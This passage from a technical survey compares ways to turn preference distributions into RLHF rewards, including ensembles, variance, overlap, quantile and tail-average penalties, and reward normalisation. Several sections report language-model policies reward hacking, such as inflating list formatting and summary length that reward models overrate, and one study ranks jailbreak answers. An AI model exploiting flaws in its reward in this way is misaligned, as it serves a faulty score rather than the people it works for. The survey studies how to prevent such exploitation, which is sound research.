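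The direct estimate can't exceed the ensemble's minimum by more than β log K, which is 0.16 for five members and β = 0.1. So unless the members' scores are very close together, using PPO's KL coefficient as β makes the entropic reward of a small ensemble nearly the same as its minimum. Taking the minimum has not done especially well in experiments.

### The optimistic form

Reversing both signs gives an optimistic summary:

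β log E_p[exp(r/β)]

Hahami and colleagues obtain it by Bayesian reasoning, without an adversary. They shift the scores so that the highest possible score is zero, then treat exp(r/β) as the probability that a response with score r is optimal. They average this probability over the uncertain score and combine it with the reference policy as a prior. The result is never below the mean. Response B gets 0.87 at β = 1 and 0.99 at β = 0.1.

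If the spread is model uncertainty, optimism gives higher rewards to the responses whose rewards are least certain, which encourages reward hacking. Optimism makes more sense when people will judge the new responses. Each round of the algorithm in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026) collects a preference between a response from the current policy and one from the previous policy, refits the reward model, and adds a bonus for uncertainty before updating the policy. If the policy then produces a response whose reward is too high, the next round of preferences can correct the reward model.

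If the spread is disagreement between people, the optimistic form has a surprisingly simple meaning. Let person i make up a share wᵢ of the population and give scores rᵢ. PPO's optimal policy for that person alone would be

πᵢ(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β) / Zᵢ(x)

where Zᵢ(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. If PPO uses the optimistic reward with the same β, its optimal policy is proportional to

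π_ref(y | x) Σᵢ wᵢ exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β) = Σᵢ wᵢ Zᵢ(x) πᵢ(y | x)

This is a mixture of the policies each person would choose, weighted by that person's share of the population times their normalising constant. PPO can reach this mixture even though it receives only one number per response.

The normalising constants can make the mixture very unequal. Suppose the reference policy produces only A and B, each half the time. Everyone scores A at 0.5, so the people who like B approve of two responses and the objectors approve of one. The objectors' policy then gets a weight of 5.3% instead of 12.5% at β = 1, and about 0.1% at β = 0.1.

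Adding 0.5 to all of one person's scores doesn't change which policy they would choose, but with β = 0.1 it multiplies their weight by 148. Comparisons can't reveal this offset, so the weights may be partly arbitrary. A developer who knows who gave each score can subtract β log Zᵢ(x) from person i's scores. The weights then equal the population shares, as if the system picked a random person for each prompt and answered with that person's policy.

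When the β in the summary equals PPO's KL coefficient, the optimistic form, the mean and the entropic reward each multiply the reference probability by an average of the factors exp(rᵢ/β), and they differ only in which average they use. The optimistic form uses the arithmetic mean, the ordinary mean reward uses the geometric mean, and the entropic reward uses the harmonic mean. An objector's factor for B at β = 0.1 is e⁻³⁰, which barely affects an arithmetic mean but pulls a harmonic mean almost to zero.

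### The 2023 ensemble experiments

The early experiments used ensembles of ordinary reward models, so they mostly penalised model uncertainty. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human judges to label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts, then trained much smaller reward models on those labels. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their random seeds. In some runs they flipped 25% of the labels at random to imitate the rate at which human annotators disagree.

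With best-of-n selection from up to 12,500 responses, the ensembles' final scores from the large reward model exceeded the average for single reward models by up to about 30% when no labels were flipped and up to about 75% when some were. With flipped labels, using the ensemble's mean still led to reward hacking, while using the variance penalty or the minimum did not.

Reward hacking was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, penalizing variance or taking the minimum reduced it but didn't eliminate it. With a KL coefficient of 0.01, both methods prevented it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse. Ensembles of four or five members gave most of the benefit.

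Most reasonable values of λ worked. Coste and colleagues set λ to 0.1 when they tracked the ensemble's variance during PPO. With the KL coefficient β at 0.01, setting λ to 1/(2β) would give 50, which is 500 times as large. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may make up for badly calibrated variances, but a gap this wide is a good reason to test their default before adopting it.

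In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) reached a less favourable conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times per task. To make the reward models' scores comparable, they added a small loss term that pushes the sum of the two scores in each training pair towards zero.

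All 25 reward models for a given task and size were about equally accurate on ordinary test data. But two models with different pretraining disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time. Training a policy with reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more, and a variance penalty relies on this disagreement to detect reward hacking.

An ensemble of reward models with different pretraining worked best. On summaries of Reddit posts, the largest such ensemble selected summaries that beat the starting model's 90% of the time, as judged by an even larger reward model. An ensemble with shared pretraining reached 87.3%, and a single model reached 85.3%. The ensemble figures use the mean reward, which was usually the best method or close to it. Subtracting the standard deviation gave similar results and was slightly better for some small models. Taking the minimum was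 generally worse than the alternatives.

Members of the ensembles also made the same mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues used PPO to train a chatbot to be helpful, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the responses in the preference data had that format. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length. Every member scored these changes highly. When all the members give a response the same score, the mean, the minimum and the entropic reward are identical, so a pessimistic reward can't correct the error.

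The two studies used different models and data, but the source of the labels may also explain part of their disagreement. Coste and colleagues' labels came from one reward model with randomly added errors, so ensemble members were less likely to learn the same mistake. Human preference data can contain a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which all the members can learn and PPO can then exaggerate.

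Ensembles need extra memory and computation even when their members share most of their parameters, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. According to *UMM-RM* (2025), designs that need less of both include one shared network with several small output layers, and ensembles of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters. A study it cites found the adapters more effective against reward hacking. But sharing parameters may make the members more alike, and Eisenstein and colleagues' results suggest that such similarity reduces the benefit of using an ensemble.

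### Newer penalties

*Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* leaves the reward alone and multiplies the KL penalty for each response by the variance of its score:

r(x, y) − σ²(x, y) log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

The policy can then move further from the reference policy where the reward model's uncertainty is low. The method still makes B less likely. If the reference policy writes A and B equally often and both have a mean of 0.5, the optimal policy writes B about 18% of the time, whereas the entropic reward with β = 0.1 would almost eliminate B.

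The paper compares this method with ordinary PPO in seven settings, with 80 trained policies per method in each. For GPT-2, the scores and variances came from ten reward models. In the other settings, a language model gave an interval of scores instead of a single score. The table shows how often a trained policy did no better than the reference policy.

| Policy | Source of scores | Ordinary PPO | Variance-weighted penalty |
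|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ten reward models | 29% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 48% | 41% |
| Mistral-7B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 36% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B | DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 29% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 39% | 16% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | DeepSeek-V3 | 29% | 24% |

The benefit was fewer bad outcomes, since the average rewards of the two methods did not differ significantly in any setting. Three of the reductions are too small to be convincing, though the paper reports all three as significant. With 80 policies per method, a standard one-sided test gives a p-value of about 0.19 for the fall from 48% to 41% and about 0.24 for each fall from 29% to 24%.

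A stronger KL penalty may explain some of the effect. Ordinary PPO used a KL coefficient of 1 in these experiments, and the new method replaced it with the variance. On a 100-point scale, an interval 20 points wide has a variance of 33 under the paper's assumptions, so the penalty would be 33 times as strong. Running ordinary PPO with a KL coefficient equal to the average variance would show whether varying the penalty between responses helps.

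Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, train a reward model that outputs a Gaussian for each response. They measure how much a response's Gaussian overlaps with those of other responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, and subtract λ times the average overlap from the response's mean. They don't use the variance as the penalty because, they argue, a standard deviation of 1 is large if other responses' means are 1 point away, while a standard deviation of 10 is small if they are 10,000 points away.

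Overlap can be a poor guide to uncertainty. Two Gaussians with a standard deviation of 1 have an overlap of 1 if their means are equal and about 0.14 if their means are 4 points apart. If all the other responses have a mean of 0 and λ = 10, a response whose mean rises from 0 to 4 gains 4 points from the mean and another 8.6 from the smaller penalty. If the reward model is wrong to rate that response so highly, the smaller penalty increases the reward for the mistake. The extra gain shrinks as the means of the policy's other responses rise to similar levels, because each response is compared with up to 10,000 recent ones.

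The overlap penalty nevertheless improved the PPO results. Sun and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter policy and scored it with a separate reward model trained on the other half of the preference data. With an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward, the score began to fall after about 1,500 steps. With the overlap penalty, it rose until about 3,000 steps and reached a higher peak. An ensemble of five Bradley–Terry models delayed the fall only slightly.

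The Gaussian reward model without the penalty was only slightly better than Bradley–Terry, so the penalty accounts for most of the improvement. At λ = 100, the policy failed to learn a stable strategy. The evaluation may also overstate the improvement, because splitting one dataset in half doesn't remove the biases that both halves share. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward model trained on the same preference data as the training reward missed some of the reward hacking that a separate language model detected.

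In 2026, Wang and colleagues found a more modest benefit. They drew samples from their diffusion reward model and ranked responses by the mean minus 0.4 standard deviations, a form of lower confidence bound. This rule would give response B −0.03 instead of 0.5. It picked better responses than the plain mean in all nine best-of-N settings they tested, but only by 0.06 to 0.38 percentage points. With 32 candidates, for example, accuracy rose from 57.64% to 57.80%. Pessimism might matter more in PPO, which gives the policy far more opportunity to exploit an overrated response.

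### When the spread is disagreement

The main objection to all these penalties is that they lower the reward for spread whether it comes from the reward model's uncertainty or from real differences of opinion. A penalty added to prevent reward hacking may therefore also train the policy to avoid any answer on which people legitimately disagree.

Several experiments show that this is a practical concern. Reversing training preferences imitates disagreement, and Sun and colleagues' overlap measure rose as they reversed more of them, up to about half. The measure was also 48% to 110% higher on unfamiliar material, such as legal questions and Japanese text, than on ordinary chat. The penalty treats both increases the same way. Wang and colleagues found that their model's samples fell into separate groups for 37.6% of the responses on which human ratings differed by at most one point, and for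 63.2% of those that received both low and high ratings. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation will tend to lower the scores of the disputed responses.

Conflicting labels can also increase the spread within an ensemble. In Coste and colleagues' experiments, the variance between members started much higher when 25% of the labels were flipped, because a limited dataset determines the scores less precisely when its labels conflict. In six of the seven settings in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, the spread was meant to come from disagreement between people. The language model was prompted to represent a diverse population judging the aesthetic value of a text, and to give a wider interval if people were likely to disagree strongly. The method then kept the policy closer to the reference policy on those texts.

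Penalising variance can remove information that a minority of users need, as the college-application chatbot example shows. Mentioning the Pell Grant is worth 10 to the 20% of users who need it and 0 to everyone else, so it has a mean of 2 and a variance of 16. Leaving it out has a mean of 0.8 and a variance of 0.16. With λ = 0.5, the rewards are −6 for mentioning the grant and 0.72 for leaving it out. The mean alone favours mentioning the grant, but the penalty reverses this because the large benefit to a minority raises the variance. The entropic reward with β = 1 is less severe, but it also favours leaving the grant out, by 0.70 to 0.22.

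That last result depends on where each person's scale starts. If we subtract 10 from both of the low-income students' scores, mentioning the grant is worth 0 to them and leaving it out is worth −10. They prefer the grant information by the same amount as before, but the entropic reward is now 0 for mentioning it and about −8.4 for leaving it out. Pessimism protects people whose losses appear as low scores. Before using it on people's opinions, a developer has to decide what a score of zero means, since comparisons don't determine this.

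Some developers may want the penalty anyway. When a low score means that a response harmed someone, it is reasonable to give that score extra weight, even if the score isn't a mistake. The adversary can also represent uncertainty about the audience. A chatbot's users may differ from the panel that rated it, so a developer might want a reward that still works if objectors are more common among users than on the panel.

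This gives a way of choosing the adversary's β separately from PPO's. To allow for B's objectors making up 25% of users instead of 12.5%, the developer would set β to about 4.7, which gives B an entropic reward of 0.27. At β = 1, the adversary raises the objectors' share from 12.5% to nearly 90%, which few developers would consider plausible. Even a well-chosen β is somewhat too cautious, because the adversary can use a different population for each response, while a real chatbot has only one.

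Another reply is to separate the two kinds of spread and penalise only model uncertainty. A developer could train several reward models that each predict a full preference distribution. Suppose five of them predict that between 10% and 15% of people object to B, in equal steps. Their predicted means range from 0.4 to 0.6, with a variance of about 0.006, which represents model uncertainty. The average variance within their predictions, which represents disagreement between people, is about 1.75. With λ = 5, penalising only model uncertainty lowers B's reward by 0.03 points, while penalising the total variance lowers it by nearly 9.

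*Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) makes a similar separation in a simpler setting, where each situation requires one decision. The developer first chooses a risk measure, such as the mean or a more cautious measure, and applies it to the estimated distribution of outcomes. The method then subtracts a bound on how much estimation error could have changed the result.

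We can apply the same idea to the mean scores of A and B. With 1,000 random ratings of each, a standard bound at 95% confidence gives a penalty of about 0.17, which leaves both responses with a reward of 0.33. With 100,000 ratings, the penalty shrinks to 0.02 and both get 0.48. Disagreement about B lowers its reward only if the developer chooses a risk measure that penalises disagreement.

The separation depends on the quality of the reward models. Hahami and colleagues state that their method requires the variance to track model uncertainty. They warn that hard labels undermine this, and they recommend training on soft labels with a loss that rewards accurate probabilities. Even then, five reward models with the same bias will agree, and the part of the spread that looks like disagreement will still include careless ratings.

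A developer can also use the spread to decide when not to trust the score. When Wang and colleagues set aside the 30% of cases where their model was least certain which response was better, accuracy on the rest rose by 4.6 to 7.3 percentage points on one benchmark and by an average of 2.8 on another. These gains aren't directly comparable with those from the lower confidence bound, which was applied to every case, but they suggest that the spread is more useful for finding doubtful decisions than for adjusting scores. Hahami and colleagues mention a system that sends such cases to a stronger AI judge. For a response like B, asking more people would be more informative. If the reward model was merely uncertain, the new ratings will resolve the uncertainty, and if people really disagree, about one in eight of the new raters will also object.

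## Using a quantile or a tail average

As the Pell Grant example showed, a variance penalty lowers a response's reward for unusually high scores as well as for low ones. Quantiles and tail averages don't have this problem, because they never fall when one person's score rises.

The τ quantile of a response's preference distribution is the lowest score s for which at least a share τ of people give s or less:

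Q(τ) = min{ s : F(s) ≥ τ }

where F(s) is the share of people who give a score of s or less. For response B, F(−3) is 12.5%, so the 12% quantile is −3 and the 13% quantile is 1. Every quantile of response A is 0.5.

The tail average is the mean score among the least satisfied share α of people. Finance calls it the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. It equals the average of all the quantiles up to α:

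T(α) = (1/α) ∫₀^α Q(τ) dτ

The worst quarter of B's scores consists of a −3 from 12.5% of people and a 1 from another 12.5%, so B's tail average is −1. At α = 1, the tail average is the ordinary mean. As α approaches zero, it approaches the minimum, and for B it equals the minimum at any α up to 12.5%.

Some papers also describe the tail average as the mean of all scores at or below the α quantile. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give this version, which is correct for continuous scores but not for B. B's 25% quantile is 1, and everyone scores it at 1 or below, so the "worst quarter" would include the whole population and average 0.5. They also give a formula that works for any distribution:

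T(α) = max over η of { η − (1/α) E[max(η − S, 0)] }

Here S is the score from a random person. At η = 1, B's objectors fall short by 4 points, which adds 0.125 × 4 = 0.5 to the expectation, so the formula gives 1 − 0.5/0.25 = −1. If the reward model outputs probabilities for fixed score levels, a developer only has to try each level as η, because one of them always gives the maximum.

### Why the tail average is steadier

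Suppose a developer uses the 12% quantile as the reward, and the reward model predicts that 11.5% of people object to B when 12.5% do. B's reward jumps from −3 to 1. With a KL coefficient of 0.1, that error multiplies the optimal policy's odds of writing B instead of A by more than 10¹⁷. The same error raises the average of the worst quarter from −1 to −0.84, and the mean from 0.5 to 0.54.

Away from the jump, the quantile doesn't change with the share of people who object. B's 12% quantile would be −3 whether 12.5% of people objected or everyone did. The average of the worst quarter keeps falling as more people object, until the share reaches a quarter.

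Jumps like this could be common in practice. Wang and colleagues analysed repeated human ratings to test their diffusion reward model and found that the ratings often clustered or split into opposite camps instead of varying slightly around a mean.

The tail averages of two distributions differ by at most the transport distance between them divided by α, the fraction of people in the tail. If a reward model's prediction has a transport loss of 0.05, its average for the worst quarter is within 0.2 of the true one. Quantiles have no such guarantee, because when people are split into two camps, moving a tiny share of them can shift a quantile across the whole gap.

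Quantiles also depend heavily on a few raters. With ten raters or fewer, the 10% quantile is the lowest score. B's true 10% quantile is −3, but ten random raters would include no objectors about 26% of the time, and the estimate would then be 1. Even with 100 raters, the estimate would be wrong about 18% of the time.

The tail average is noisy too, but less so. With eight raters, the worst quarter is the two lowest scores. For B, their average is 1 about 34% of the time, −1 about 39% of the time and −3 about 26% of the time. The estimate averages −0.84, which is slightly too high.

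Like the median, a quantile has the advantage of depending only on the order of the scores. If the worst category scored −4 instead of −3, the average of B's worst quarter would fall by 0.5, four times as much as the mean. A developer who uses a tail average therefore needs to be more confident in the score given to the worst category.

### Choosing the fraction

The entropic reward came from an adversary that is penalized for changing the population. The tail average comes from an adversary that faces no penalty but can multiply any group's share by at most 1/α. With α = 0.25, this adversary can raise B's objectors from 12.5% of the population to 50%, which makes the mean −1.

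This makes α fairly easy to interpret. A developer who worries that objectors may be twice as common among users as on the panel can set α to 0.5, which gives B a reward of 0. B then ties with A if 6.25% of people object to it. With α = 0.25 they tie at 3.1%, which is still less strict than the entropic reward with β = 1.

The formula with η also allows a developer to train on a tail average using one random rater per response. If η is the response's α quantile, the reward for a rating S is

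η − (1/α) max(η − S, 0)

and its expected value is the tail average. For B with α = 0.25, a satisfied rater produces a reward of 1 and an objector produces −15, which average to −1. The variance is 16 times as large as with the raw scores, so this needs many more ratings. It also needs a good estimate of each response's quantile, so it doesn't remove the need to learn a distribution.

### Ranking jailbreak answers by a low quantile

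Siththaranjan and colleagues used reward models trained on the pooled helpfulness and harmlessness labels to score each response by the 0.01 quantile of its predicted distribution. They then checked how often the harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt ranked above the safe one.

| Reward model and summary | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, single score | 25.1% | 68.2% |
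| Gaussian, mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Gaussian, 0.01 quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, 0.01 quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

One prompt asks for an encyclopedia article about the tools needed to cut down a stop sign. The standard model scored the article above a refusal. The Gaussian model also gave the article a higher mean, but with a wider spread, because the article is both helpful and harmful. The article's 0.01 quantile was therefore lower than the refusal's.

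For the categorical model, using the quantile instead of the mean reduced the number of harmful preferences from 60 to 25 out of 187 pairs without lowering helpfulness accuracy. Part of that improvement only makes up for switching models, since the standard model had 47 harmful preferences. But 25 is also well below 47, a difference that would be surprising if it came only from the choice of prompts. The Gaussian model's 38 is less convincing, and that model lost two points of helpfulness accuracy. Its 0.01 quantile is also just the mean minus 2.33 standard deviations, which makes it a standard-deviation penalty.

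The 0.01 level is hard to interpret as a share of people. Each labelling instruction supplied about half the labels, so a much less extreme quantile might have worked as well. The categorical model's training loss also included a small bonus for spreading probability across its ten score levels, so some of the lowest 1% may reflect that rather than a real objection.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested only how the reward models ranked existing responses, and didn't train a policy on this reward with PPO. During PPO, a policy could find harmful responses for which the reward model wrongly predicts a narrow distribution, and the quantile would not protect against those.

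### Dorka's risk-aware reward

Dorka did use a quantile reward model for reinforcement learning. It predicts 19 quantiles for each response, from 5% to 95% in steps of 5 percentage points. Despite the model's name, the policy's reward isn't a quantile or a tail average. It is

E[−exp(−λr)]

where λ controls how much weight low scores get. Dorka applies the function −exp(−λr) to each of the 19 quantiles and averages the results.

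With λ = 1, the exact reward is −0.61 for response A and −2.83 for response B. Computing B's reward from the 19 quantiles instead gives −2.44, because only two of them (the 5% and 10% quantiles) are −3, as if 10.5% of people objected. If 4% of people objected, none of the quantiles would be −3, so the response would get the same reward as one with no objectors.

This reward ranks individual responses in the same order as the entropic reward with β = 1/λ, but training also depends on the size of the differences. With λ = 1, if everyone gives a response the same score, raising that score from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.24 to the reward, while raising it from −3 to −2.5 adds 7.9. The policy therefore has a strong incentive to avoid bad responses even when everyone agrees they are bad.

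Dorka fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, then trained two policies from it, one with the mean of the predicted distribution as its reward and one with the risk-aware reward. He trained both with RLOO, a simpler algorithm than PPO that has no value network. In this experiment, RLOO sampled two responses per prompt and used each one's reward as the baseline for the other.

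The two policies had similar mean rewards, but the risk-aware policy had higher predicted quantiles from 5% to 25%. Dorka concludes that the risk-aware policy produces fewer very poor responses. However, Dorka used the same reward model to train and evaluate the policies, and trained only one policy per reward. The result shows that a policy can learn to raise the predicted lower tail without an obvious loss in the predicted mean. Human ratings would be needed to show that fewer people disliked the risk-aware policy's responses.

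### Risk across raters and risk across responses

Dorka's result also doesn't show which kind of risk fell. A policy can be risky because people disagree about what it writes, or because it sometimes writes something that everyone dislikes. The table compares three policies with the same mean score, 0.5.

| Policy | Average reward if each response is scored by its worst quarter of raters | Average of the worst quarter of responses, each scored by its mean |
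|---|---|---|
| Always writes A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Always writes B | −1 | 0.5 |
| Writes a response everyone scores 1 seven times in eight, and one everyone scores −3 otherwise | 0.5 | −1 |

A tail average over raters penalises the policy that always writes B, but not the one that occasionally writes a terrible response. A tail average over responses penalises the second policy but not the first. Dorka's reward penalises both equally. With λ = 1, each policy has an expected reward of −2.83.

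Most recent work on risk-averse training of language models is about risk across responses. *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) lets users request improvements at chosen quantiles of the rewards for a model's outputs. *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (2025) limits the tail of human scores across responses, but each response's score can be an average over its annotators, which removes their disagreement from the calculation. *DARC* (2026) accounts for disagreement when choosing among responses, but its reported tail measure is an average over the worst 10% of prompts.

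Liu and colleagues give each response a single reward, which includes the KL penalty, and maximise the average reward of the lowest-scoring fraction α of responses to each prompt. The policy receives α as an input, so a user can choose how cautious it is without retraining. A second network predicts the reward threshold η for each prompt and α. Training adjusts this threshold until about a fraction α of the policy's responses score below it.

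Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model. They trained the adjustable policy at five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9 and tested it at values in between. An automated cost model scored safety, and a classifier scored how positive the policy's film reviews were. Higher is better in every column.

| Policy | Safety, worst 20% | Safety, worst 80% | Sentiment, worst 20% | Sentiment, worst 80% |
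|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Trained only at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained only at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Adjustable α | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The policies trained only at one value of α used an earlier method from *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025). After training at α = 0.9, which is close to maximising the mean, the worst fifth of the film reviews scored below the starting model's worst fifth. The sentiment results varied a lot between random seeds, but they illustrate how a policy with a good average can still produce bad responses. The more cautious training at α = 0.1 lowered the average over the worst 80% of responses on this task, but not on the safety task. In the earlier paper, very strong risk aversion raised the reward but also perplexity, a measure of how improbable the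 text is under a language model.

Liu and colleagues also used a separate language model to judge the responses, and the adjustable policy did about as well as policies trained for individual values of α. They acknowledge that their evaluation relies mainly on reward and cost models, and that human evaluation would be valuable.

*RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to mathematics, where a program marks each answer right or wrong. The method groups questions into bundles of five and adds up the marks in each. Bundles scoring in the lowest 20% get extra weight, and those in the top 20% get no extra credit for scoring above the 80% quantile. On six hard mathematics benchmarks, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 46.65%, compared with 40.41% for GRPO and 43.87% for DAPO, an improved version of GRPO. On one of the hardest, the 2024 AIME, the lead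 over DAPO amounts to two questions out of 30.

The average training reward was almost the same as with GRPO, so the gain came from the lower tail. Ren and colleagues argue that GRPO gets no signal from a question when all sampled answers are wrong, because they have the same reward. Bundling avoids this by mixing hard questions with others, and it seems essential. On two easier benchmarks, their method averaged 68.25% with bundles of five but 65.80% without bundling, slightly below GRPO's 66.55%.

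These results are a reason to consider risk-averse training when a policy sometimes writes very bad responses, but they don't show whether a developer should use a tail average when people disagree. Nobody disputes the answers in Ren and colleagues' experiments, and Liu and colleagues start from a reward that already reduces any disagreement to one number. If that number is the mean, response B gets 0.5, and their method doesn't discourage B any more than A.

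A tail average over raters depends only on the response, so it can be the reward in ordinary PPO. A tail average over responses also depends on what else the policy might write for the same prompt, so Liu and colleagues need a threshold that changes during training. A developer who cares about both kinds of risk can use the tail average over raters as the reward and then apply Liu and colleagues' method to it, with a separate α for each. Sampling more responses from the policy is easy, but getting reliable information about the least satisfied raters requires more human ratings.

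## Scaling the reward and setting the KL penalty

The effect of a preference summary on the policy depends on how large the resulting rewards are relative to the KL coefficient β. Rewards affect the optimal policy only through the differences between responses to the same prompt, divided by β. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and multiplying all rewards by c has the same effect as dividing β by c. If the multiplier varies between prompts, each prompt in effect has its own KL coefficient.

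Other increasing transformations keep the order of the responses but change the gaps between their rewards. Suppose the reference policy writes three responses equally often, their rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and β is 1. The optimal policy writes them 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. Squaring the rewards changes these shares to 2%, 5% and 94%.

The formula for the optimal policy also helps the developer choose β. A variance penalty with λ = 0.5 puts response B 0.875 below response A. If the developer wants that gap to make B ten times less likely relative to A, β should be 0.875/ln 10, or about 0.38. With β = 0.1, the same gap makes B about 6,300 times less likely.

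Some developers train in rounds, using the policy from one round as the reference policy for the next. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) shows that N rounds with KL coefficient β have the same optimum as one round with β/N. Small changes in each round can therefore compound into a large change from the original reference policy.

### Normalisation and clipping

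Many developers standardise rewards by subtracting a running mean μ and dividing by a running standard deviation s, both computed over recent responses. With μ subtracted, the value network doesn't have to learn a large offset. Dividing by s makes a KL coefficient of β equivalent to βs on the original reward scale. For example, if β = 0.1 and s = 0.4, the effective coefficient is 0.04. If the policy's rewards become more alike during training, s falls and the KL penalty weakens, even at a fixed β.

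PPO implementations often normalise the advantages in each batch too. If the KL penalty is part of the reward, as in Ziegler and colleagues' method, normalising scales the reward and the penalty together, so their relative weight stays the same. GRPO usually adds the KL penalty to the loss separately, so dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales only the reward.

Normalizing rewards within each group, as GRPO does, can erase the difference between a mild summary of the preference distribution and a strict one. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of responses A and B. If the summary assigns 0.5 to A and −0.03 to B, their advantages are 1 and −1. If it assigns −3 to B instead, the advantages are still 1 and −1. The size of B's penalty matters only when the group also contains other responses.

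Clipping limits rewards to a range, such as one standard deviation either side of the mean. If two responses have rewards beyond the same limit, clipping makes those rewards equal, so PPO no longer learns from the difference between them. This may reduce reward hacking by capping very high rewards, but it can also undo a deliberate penalty. For example, if recent rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, clipping to this range raises B's reward from −3 to 0.

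Clipping people's scores before summarising them is riskier than clipping the finished summary, which can create ties between responses but can't reverse their order. If the developer raises every individual score below −1 to −1, for example, B's mean becomes 0.75 and B ranks above A.

### Normalising after a variance penalty

Standardising also interferes with a variance penalty. Suppose the policy writes A, B and a third response, D, equally often, and everyone scores D at −0.5. For each response, the developer takes the mean of people's scores, subtracts λ times their variance, and divides the result by s, the standard deviation of the three penalised rewards.

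| λ | s | A's lead over B after dividing | A's lead over D after dividing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.47 | 0 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.72 | 2.44 | 1.39 |
| 2 | 1.47 | 2.38 | 0.68 |

When λ doubles from 1 to 2, A's lead over B shrinks slightly instead of doubling. A's lead over D halves, although nobody disagrees about either response. The larger disagreement penalty raises s, which shrinks every gap in reward. On the original scale, the effective KL coefficient about triples between λ = 0 and λ = 2, so a developer who compares values of λ is unintentionally comparing KL coefficients too. If the disagreement penalty gets the policy to stop writing B, s falls to 0.5 and the KL penalty weakens again.

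Dividing people's scores by k before applying a variance penalty changes the trade-off between mean and variance, because the mean shrinks by a factor of k and the variance by k². To keep the same trade-off, the developer has to multiply the penalty weight λ by k. The entropic reward's β has to be divided by k. Means, quantiles, tail averages and standard-deviation penalties need no correction.

Fixing the scale first is safer. The developer measures the mean and standard deviation of scores once, on responses from the reference policy, and uses them to standardise all scores throughout training. The developer then chooses λ, computes the summary and finally sets the KL coefficient. Subtracting a constant after that is harmless, but dividing by a running standard deviation would bring the problem back.

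### Sigmoid rewards

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, compared several of these transformations in PPO. Their own proposal, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the policy's response y with M responses y₁, …, y_M from the reference policy:

reward = (1/M) Σₘ σ( r(x, y) − r(x, yₘ) )

Under the Bradley–Terry model, each term is the probability that the new response beats one of the reference responses. The reward therefore estimates a Borda count in which the competitors are responses from the reference policy. It lies between 0 and 1 and rises fastest when the new response is about as good as the reference responses.

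They also tested an earlier log-sigmoid reward, log σ(r − r₈₅), where r₈₅ is an estimate of the 85th percentile of the reference responses' rewards. Both transformations flatten out for very good responses, but only the sigmoid also flattens out for very bad ones. For two responses 3 and 6 points below the comparison score, the sigmoid rewards differ by only 0.045, while the log-sigmoid rewards differ by 2.95. The sigmoid therefore gives a bad response little more reward than a terrible one, which weakens summaries of the preference distribution that are designed to punish severe objections.

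As with clipping, applying either function to people's scores before averaging can change the order of responses. With a comparison score of 0.5, the average sigmoid is 0.50 for A and 0.55 for B, so B ranks higher. The average log-sigmoid is −0.69 for A and −0.86 for B, so A ranks higher. Applying either function to the two means would leave A and B tied.

Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on about 33,000 examples. They then used DeepSeek-V3 to compare each trained policy with the starting model on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark, adjusting for response length.

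| Reward given to PPO | Win rate against the starting model | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% | 1.51 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

The starting model scored 4.56 on MT-Bench, so training had made the first three policies nearly useless. Fu and colleagues argue that very large rewards make the value network's predictions unstable, which makes updates too large. Clipping failed even though it limits rewards, perhaps because its limits follow the running mean and so rise with the policy's scores.

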